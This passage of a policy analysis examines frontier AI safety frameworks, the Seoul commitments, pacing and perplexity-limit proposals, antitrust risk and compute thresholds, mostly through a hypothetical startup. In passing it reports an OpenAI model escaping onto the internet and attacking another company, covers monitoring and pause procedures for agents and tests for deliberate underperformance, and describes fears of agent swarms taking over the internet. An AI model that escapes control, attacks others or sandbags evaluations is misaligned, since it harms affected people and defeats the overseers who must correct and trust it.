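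OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and stopped distinguishing low from medium risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists new research categories, such as whether a model can hide its abilities or resist being shut down. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the changes as a sharper focus and stronger requirements. OpenAI also reserved the right to change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

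OpenAI previously monitored only the internal work it considered riskiest. In August 2026, after that summer's security incidents, it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of a model called Sol. It had not yet revised its safety framework to match, but announced that it would.

Google's April 2026 revision added lower "tracked" levels, including one in the research domain for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the revision an improvement, but describes its governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on Google's own judgment.

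### Departing staff and competitors

All three policies leave the final decision to the company that wrote them. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network asking OpenAI to explain how its Critical threshold worked if the incident didn't meet it. OpenAI had been treating its newest model as High rather than Critical, and its framework doesn't let critics overrule that decision.

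Companies can also rewrite their policies easily. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company published five versions between February and July 2026. It must publish each version by the day it takes effect and list what changed.

Anthropic's policy places no safety obligations on employees who leave for a new company. Its one clause on former staff bars non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns about Anthropic. Neyshabur and Mehta, who left to found Mirendil, therefore have no duty under the policy to test Mirendil's models. Google's framework covers Google's models, so the founders of Discovery Loop likewise have no duty under it to test their new company's models. The founders have seen how a large company handles a worrying result,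 and that experience may be very valuable, but neither policy requires them to use it.

Startups can affect the large companies' policies in return. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. It will delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, it must at least match those competitors' safety measures before continuing development.

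A new entrant without a safety policy can weaken the commitments of companies that have one. Suppose that Example Labs has no safety policy and looks likely to build a highly capable model soon. Anthropic then can't claim that it is alone in the lead or that all its competitors have made a convincing case for safety, so neither of its promises to delay applies. This is a reading of the policy's wording, and Anthropic would have to judge whether a startup was that close. Large competitors may already have the same effect.

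### Could a lab of 30 people comply?

The first argument for smaller companies adopting these policies is that a template is free. METR (2025) has written an example policy for a hypothetical developer and put it in the public domain as a Word file, with placeholders for the company's own details. Anthropic recommends that whoever decides which developers must analyze their risks should spare smaller ones unnecessary work, and notes that a single analysis can cover a broad category of models.

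A small laboratory also has some advantages. Its agents already log their experiments because they need the logs to choose the next ones, so it has part of what "eyes on everything" requires. It can separate its agents' computers from the internet before years of shared services build up, whereas OpenAI had to move its workloads to safer systems one by one, and many workloads stood idle in the meantime. A staff of 30 can also agree quickly on who may stop an experiment.

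Example Labs could afford even the computing cost of monitoring its agents. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If Example Labs spent $50 million a year on running agents and monitored all of them at that rate, it would pay another $10 million a year. That is a lot for a precaution, but the company has raised $650 million.

New startups lack the staff to do as much safety work as large AI companies. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* ("Google moves its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind"; Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that about 90 specialists assess the risks of Google's Gemini models, three times the entire staff of Example Labs. Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a single model, lists threat modeling, outside testing and a check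 for deliberate underperformance by models in its table of contents.

When OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company pages its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about four full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. Doing this for all three teams would take more than a third of the staff of a 30-person company. A small laboratory would use an on-call rota instead, and the person on call might well be the researcher whose experiment triggered the alert.

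Other clauses assume a large organization. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version is redacted too heavily. It also lets staff report violations anonymously, which is difficult in a small company where everyone knows who worked on what. For one safety goal, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes comparing an automated attacker with the combined efforts of hundreds of bug bounty participants, outsiders who are paid for finding ways around its safeguards. A startup without a public product has no comparable group of outside testers.

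Limited access to the model can also be an obstacle. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, which requires control of the computers that run the model. A startup that rents Claude sees only its inputs and outputs. It could still monitor its agents' actions and rely on the supplier's tests for biological or cyber risks. But those tests won't show what the model can do after the startup has made thousands of rounds of changes to the software around it.

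The thresholds for automated research are the hardest part to copy, because each company has defined them in terms of its own research. OpenAI compares its researchers with their own work in 2024, when none of the three startups existed. Anthropic needs a record of progress over at least three generations of models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that would teach a newcomer how to measure acceleration, to avoid speeding up other developers. Its replacement test would mean something different at Example Labs. A model that could replace 20 researchers at a startup is close to what the startup's investors are paying for, and it would be a smaller advance, and might arrive much sooner, than one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff.

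A small laboratory could therefore easily adopt a short policy covering isolation, logging, outside help after an incident and the authority to stop. Well-funded startups have little excuse for not having one. Such a policy would mostly help a company catch agents that misbehave visibly, as OpenAI's did in July. It would be less help in deciding whether automated research has become dangerously fast, a question on which Anthropic and METR could not fully agree even with access to the private data.

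## The Seoul commitments and later joint pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would write safety policies by a set date. Without a promised deadline, a busy startup may never write one. The British government published the text and the list of signatories as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

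### What the signatories promised

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. Signatories also promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

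These promises cover development as well as release, so they would reach Example Labs' internal research if the company signed. They are also easy to satisfy, because each company chooses its own thresholds, decides when testing during training is appropriate, and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and finds the Seoul commitments among the lightest. Unlike most of the others, they don't protect whistleblowers, who may be outsiders' only source of information about a laboratory that releases nothing.

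The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. This definition has no minimum for computation, revenue or staff, so being small doesn't exempt a startup. Read literally, however, it excludes a model that falls even slightly short of the best available, and the standard rises as better models are released. A coding model like Mirendil-Base might also not count as general-purpose. But the definition includes systems, so agents that a startup builds around a rented Claude model could count even if the startup has never trained a large model.

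### Who signed and who delivered

The original sixteen signatories were mostly established companies. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI at Seoul AI Summit* (2024) named most of them, including Amazon and Samsung. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also listed Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East. Four more companies had joined by February 2025. METR counted twelve published safety policies in 2025, all from signatories.

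| | Original signatories | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in METR's 2025 count | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| No policy in that count | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a policy before Seoul, and several of the others published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably prompted some companies to publish. xAI released only a draft and took six months to produce the final version it had promised within three. METR compares the policies without grading them, but SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored all twelve between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria in late 2025.

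The eight companies without a policy faced no formal consequence. The commitments include no penalty and no procedure for expelling a signatory. CSIS still counted 20 signatories in an analysis that runs to June 2026. Some of the eight may have published a policy since METR's count.

Magic is the most useful precedent for a new entrant. In 2024 it was a coding startup with about two dozen staff, and it too hoped to automate AI research. Its policy relied first on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems that is easy to run. Once a model scored above 50%, Magic would add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before developing its models much further. A startup copying this policy today would need a harder benchmark, but it could still put off most of the work without leaving the date entirely to its own judgment.

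The Seoul commitments set no entry test and describe no way to apply. The British government keeps the list of signatories and last updated it on February 7, 2025, when it added the newer ones. Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop did not exist then, so they cannot be on it. There is also little sign that anyone is recruiting new signatories. Governments gathered the original signatures for a safety summit, and according to CSIS, later summits have shifted toward investment, sovereignty and adoption. A startup could still adopt the same commitments on its own website without an invitation.

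### The Frontier Model Forum and government testing

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint projects. Example Labs deploys nothing, and without a safety policy it would struggle to show that commitment. The conditions favor companies that already take safety seriously over those that most need the forum's influence, though they make sense for a group whose members exchange sensitive findings.

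Governments have made separate agreements to test companies' models. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

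The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026, the White House set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. CSIS reports that officials had briefly considered a mandatory review after Anthropic restricted the release of a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

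A startup could presumably ask for its own agreement. Timing is the harder problem, because these agreements provide for tests before public release, and a laboratory like Example Labs may never release anything publicly.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

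The accord covers training, so it fits automated research better than the testing agreements do, but it has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The six companies can negotiate further limits at these meetings, but the startups are not included.

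Two signatories have a financial interest in the new entrants. Nvidia invested in Recursive, and Google owns part of Mirendil and rents it chips. The four layers that Mascellino lists apply to a company's own models, and none requires a signatory to ask for similar controls at a startup it funds.

### Calls to slow the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear.

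Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that companies should improve their models more slowly, without halting training. His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though this was not part of their task. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

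Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with them, and he proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

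Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay. Karpf is not reassured, because Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, raises the more basic objection that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. A chief executive who agrees with the essay commits to very little until someone attaches a number to it.

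### A limit based on pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* comparing developers by pretraining loss, the error a model makes when it predicts unseen text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss. Developers would agree on a limit and commit not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

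Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 50% for the correct next token.

That window is narrow. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross a window 0.02 wide at the old pace but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, so even a small measurement error would matter.

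The proposal is attractive to anyone worried about automated research because loss measures the resulting model, whether people or agents made the improvements. A rule based on loss would not have to define automation, which has proved difficult elsewhere.

Comparing companies is harder because loss is usually averaged per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 1.4 on a word, the one that splits it into two tokens has a loss of 0.7 per token, while the one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.47. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this particular distortion.

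A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. If the test text contained a Z, the model's perplexity would be infinite, and it would appear very weak. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Pachocki does not name an auditor.

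Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarizes two of Anthropic's concerns: companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

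The record supports Kaplan on reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have permitted most of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

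Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor the proposal as a first standard that companies could extend. That seems reasonable for the large developers, but the proposal would do much less at a startup. Recursive's published results come from improving small models and pieces of code, so it could probably accept Pachocki's limit without changing that work.

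### The antitrust suit

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a public safety argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

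In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one. Whether they can depends largely on what the talks cover, since sharing a method for detecting deceptive models is very different from agreeing to limit how capable next year's models can be.

Pachocki wrote that developers should "jointly endeavour" to set norms. Kaplan describes the same proposal as one that laboratories could adopt "individually". That may be the safer wording, since a company is normally free to slow down on its own. Acting individually would also let a startup adopt a published limit without joining a group, and the leading laboratories would not need to bring another competitor into their discussions.

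### Whether a pact would hold back an outsider

Suppose Example Labs is behind the leaders by a year of their progress and advances at half their speed. Without a pact, it falls further behind. If the leaders stop at a fixed limit, it catches up in two years and can then pass them. If they only halve their speed, it stays the same distance behind. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so slowing the leaders could gain much of that time without letting a typical outsider catch up. A complete two-year stop would be more dangerous because a company like Example Labs could catch up by the end of it.

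But an outsider's speed depends partly on the leaders' progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower progress at the American frontier would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The same should hold for American startups. Discovery Loop planned to begin with other companies' frontier models, so if those models stopped improving, it would slow down somewhat too.

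This effect weakens if the leaders keep making discoveries they have agreed not to use. Larsen and colleagues warn that such discoveries could leak or be stolen, and speed up companies outside the pact. Staff could also legally take them elsewhere, at least as general know-how. A researcher whose best idea has sat unused for a year would have an extra reason to leave and start a company, as the founders of Mirendil and Discovery Loop did. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit both training runs and progress on training algorithms.

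Extending a pact to startups on equal terms could be very hard on them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and shift computing away from improving capabilities. In their example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. A large company could earn money from the computing it shifted to customers. Example Labs has no customers, so under a 20% cap it would have only safety research to run on the rest of its rented chips.

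Some suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". But a voluntary pact that binds only the leaders gives them little protection, since it slows them without slowing anyone else. Trent's objection is stronger against a law that imposed the leaders' terms on newcomers.

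The leaders would also need to know how close the outsiders were. Anthropic's promises to delay already depend on what its competitors are doing, and the members of a joint limit would face the same pressure if an unbound startup seemed about to overtake them. Mowshowitz wants "aspiring frontier labs", as well as the large companies, to publish their loss. For a startup that has pretrained its own model, this would take little more than one evaluation run. The leaders would then have less excuse to abandon a limit because of a rumor.

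## Compute thresholds and what a startup's budget buys

Laws on advanced AI mostly set thresholds by training compute rather than pretraining loss. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier developers sets one at 10^26. A startup with $650 million can afford to exceed either threshold, but it can also spend all of that money on automated research without coming near them.

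### Why regulators count operations

Regulators would like to know which models may be dangerous before anyone builds them. Capability tests need a working model, but a company can estimate the computation for a large training run in advance, because it has to decide how many chips to rent, and for how long, before it starts. An auditor can check the estimate against the bills afterward. Computation is also roughly comparable between companies, unlike loss per token.

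The count used to be a good guide to capability as well. In an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training computation when the EU drafted its law. A company that spent more on pretraining got a larger model trained on more text, which made it reliably better.

For a language model, the usual estimate is

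FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

When the network predicts a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about 4 more. Many recent models use only part of the network for any one token, and then only those active parameters count. A model with 100 billion active parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs

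6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 10% below the EU's line. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it across.

### What the thresholds cost

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. But it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second is a reasonable assumption for a large run. That gives about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes about 70 million.

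The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, but companies still rent it widely enough for it to have a market price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million and 10^26 about $190 million. At the advertised price, they cost about $25 million and $245 million. Example Labs could therefore cross the EU's 10^25 threshold with 3 to 4% of its $650 million, and California's 10^26 threshold with 29 to 38%.

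The same arithmetic shows roughly what the real startups' money would buy if they spent each sum on a single training run, using H100s at $2.74 an hour.

| Sum | Chip-hours | FLOP in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| $19 million | 7 million | 10^25 |
| Mirendil's Google contract, at least $100 million | 36 million | 5 × 10^25 |
| $190 million | 69 million | 10^26 |
| Recursive's Amazon contract, $410 million | 150 million | 2.2 × 10^26 |
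| Example Labs' funding, $650 million | 237 million | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Discovery Loop's or Mirendil's funding, $1.2 billion | 438 million | 6.3 × 10^26 |

The table shows only what the companies could afford. The two cloud contracts run for several years and may cover other chips at other prices. If Recursive spread its Amazon contract evenly over three years, one year's share would buy about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold of 10^26 even if all of it went into training one model. A run of 10^26 FLOP would also need about 32,000 H100s for three months, and few startups would risk that much on one run. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only a tenth as many chips, and all three companies could easily pay for one, though none has said whether it has done so.

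These prices could easily be off by a factor of two. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a company that trained in 8-bit might pay only $95 million for 10^26 FLOP. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out data, staff, failed runs and the many trial runs before a large one.

### The same money in small experiments

Suppose Example Labs spends $500 million on 10,000 experiments, at $50,000 each. Each experiment gets about 18,000 chip-hours, or 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. In total, the company uses 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2.6 times California's threshold. But if each experiment trains a separate model, each model uses only about 1/380 of the EU's threshold and 1/3,800 of California's.

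Discovery Loop's published figures allow a rough version of this calculation for a real company. If it had spent its entire $1.2 billion on the 5,000 improvement loops that Dean reported, the average loop would have used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the EU's threshold. The true average must be much lower, since the company had only just announced the money. Running 5,000 loops doesn't require any very large run, although the average can't rule one out.

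Small experiments can matter a great deal because some of their findings also hold at larger scale, as Karpathy's 20 changes did. A startup could sell or publish such a finding, or take it into a merger, without training a large model itself. But many findings fail at larger scale, and the only sure way to test one is to pay for a bigger run.

Large developers also do most of their computing outside any single training run. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP at H100 rental prices would cost about 2% of that. Much of the rest goes to serving Anthropic's customers, whereas Example Labs would spend nearly all of its computing budget on research.

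### What the count misses

A startup needs much less computation if it builds on a pretrained model. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% through reinforcement learning that took about a fifth of the computation used to pretrain the underlying model. If Example Labs downloaded the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and added reinforcement learning in the same proportion, it would use 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $3.4 million. The finished model would have taken a total of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, but Example Labs would have performed only a sixth of that computation. Whether the rest counts toward Example Labs' total depends on the wording of each law.

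In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student learns much faster than it would from ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count the computation used to train the student but not the teacher. This matters less when one company trains both, since the teacher may exceed the threshold on its own. If the teacher belongs to someone else, the student's developer may have no model above any threshold.

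Developers also use models to write training text. Generating this synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining, an unusually high share. The EU counts such computation toward its threshold, while President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Deciding which computation should count is getting harder, because models now also filter data, build practice tasks and write the rubrics for scoring them. The Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained partly in practice environments that other models had generated, including the tools and tasks. Rules also tend to leave out the computation used to build reward models, the separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. At a company whose agents design and judge experiments all day, a large part of the research budget could fall into these categories.

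Even a rule that counts every operation gives them all the same weight. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The additional training for o1 likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining computation, but o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer. Epoch AI argues that spending the same computation on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index.

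A training count also excludes most of the computation used to run a model. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, a third of what training on one takes. The 100-billion-parameter model could therefore generate 45 trillion tokens with as much computation as its training took, and a training threshold would count none of this unless the text became training data. Computation at this stage affects what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limits on how much computing agents could use in its tests changed both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Good software around a model also makes it more capable. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which gives Claude access to programming tools and files and makes it a far better programmer without any extra training.

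It can be unclear where one training run ends and the next begins, because developers sometimes continue pretraining an old model and release the result under a new name. If a rule counted each stage separately, a company could exceed any threshold in small steps without triggering it, so the rule has to add up the compute used across all of a model's versions. Epoch AI does something similar in its statistics, counting DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it as one model. A company could still divide the work among separate models. Ten specialist models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would use 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total without any of them reaching the EU's threshold.

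A startup might do any of this to avoid regulation, but there are also ordinary commercial reasons for all of it. Distilled models are cheaper to run, and downloading a good model saves tens of millions of dollars. A regulator who finds a company just below a compute threshold will struggle to prove why it is there.

### Anthropic's disclosure

AI companies usually keep secret how much computation they use for training, so most public discussion of thresholds has relied on outside estimates. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published a post containing its loss curve, in which Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many considerably less.

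*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a short post on LessWrong, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. The reinforcement learning behind these models therefore did not push them over the threshold. The company's largest models may still be above it. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more compute.

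Nesov's reply also shows how hard it is to estimate these figures from outside. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he lowered the estimate to about 25,000 H100s and revised his assumptions about the number format, model size and the amount of training text. He could base his estimates on models that Anthropic sells to the public at known prices, but outsiders have no such evidence for a startup without a product.

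*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs in training", 2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish's view that compute tracks frontier progress less well than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He argued that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and he said that relying on it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

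If McCandlish is right about that incident, the threshold is too high to cover some of the largest developers' work, as well as that of small companies. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the recommendation somewhat more credible, since companies rarely ask for rules that affect them most.

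The disclosure understates what a startup would have to spend to reach the frontier. Training a model with less than 10^26 FLOP would cost under $190 million at H100 rental prices, which Example Labs could afford. But that figure excludes the years of experiments through which Anthropic found its efficient methods. A newcomer would have to rediscover those methods, hire people who know them, or find something better. The founders of Mirendil and Discovery Loop bring some of that knowledge from their previous jobs. If their startups also automate the search for better methods, they could build a capable model for less than Anthropic spends, and they would have even less reason to cross a compute threshold.

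### How quickly a fixed line loses its meaning

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation a newer model needs to match an older one falls by a factor of about six each year. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. The researchers therefore based their estimate on a statistical model that places many benchmarks and AI models on a single scale.

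If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, it should need 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years. With rental prices held at $2.74 an hour, the cost falls like this:

| Years later | FLOP needed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $190 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $32 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $5.3 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.9 million |

At a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model drops below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP that month would have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 by December 2026, for around $7 million. Example Labs could train such a model with a small part of its budget and stay below both thresholds.

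The Washington think tank CNAS had earlier projected that better chips and algorithms together would cut the cost of reaching a given capability about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At the newer rate of sixfold a year, better algorithms alone would produce the same reduction in under four years. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, a little more than these estimates suggest. If training computation grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI has assumed, and efficiency grows sixfold, algorithms contribute about 54% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

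The sixfold figure is uncertain. It is an average, and gains at one model size may not carry over to another. Some of the apparent efficiency of small models probably comes from distillation, which shifts part of the computation to a larger teacher model. The rate could also change, especially if automated research succeeds. But even at threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from California's threshold to the EU's in about two years, and legislatures rarely revise a technical definition that often.

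Before Anthropic's disclosure, much of the concern was that thresholds would soon cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from about 10 in a cautious scenario to 80 in an aggressive one, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) expected between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

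Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to cover the few most advanced models at any time needs a threshold that rises as the leading developers spend more, while a law meant to cover every model able to help make a biological weapon needs one that falls, because reaching that ability takes less compute each year. A fixed threshold would not serve either purpose for long. The second purpose is harder to achieve, since a threshold that falls sixfold a year would soon cover universities and hobbyists, most of whose models are harmless.

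### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that critics expect too much of a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to detect models that may be risky. Crossing a threshold would lead to a notification, then to tests and a risk assessment, and the results would help decide what safeguards the developer needs. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Such a rule can tolerate some error, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would face some paperwork and testing rather than a ban.

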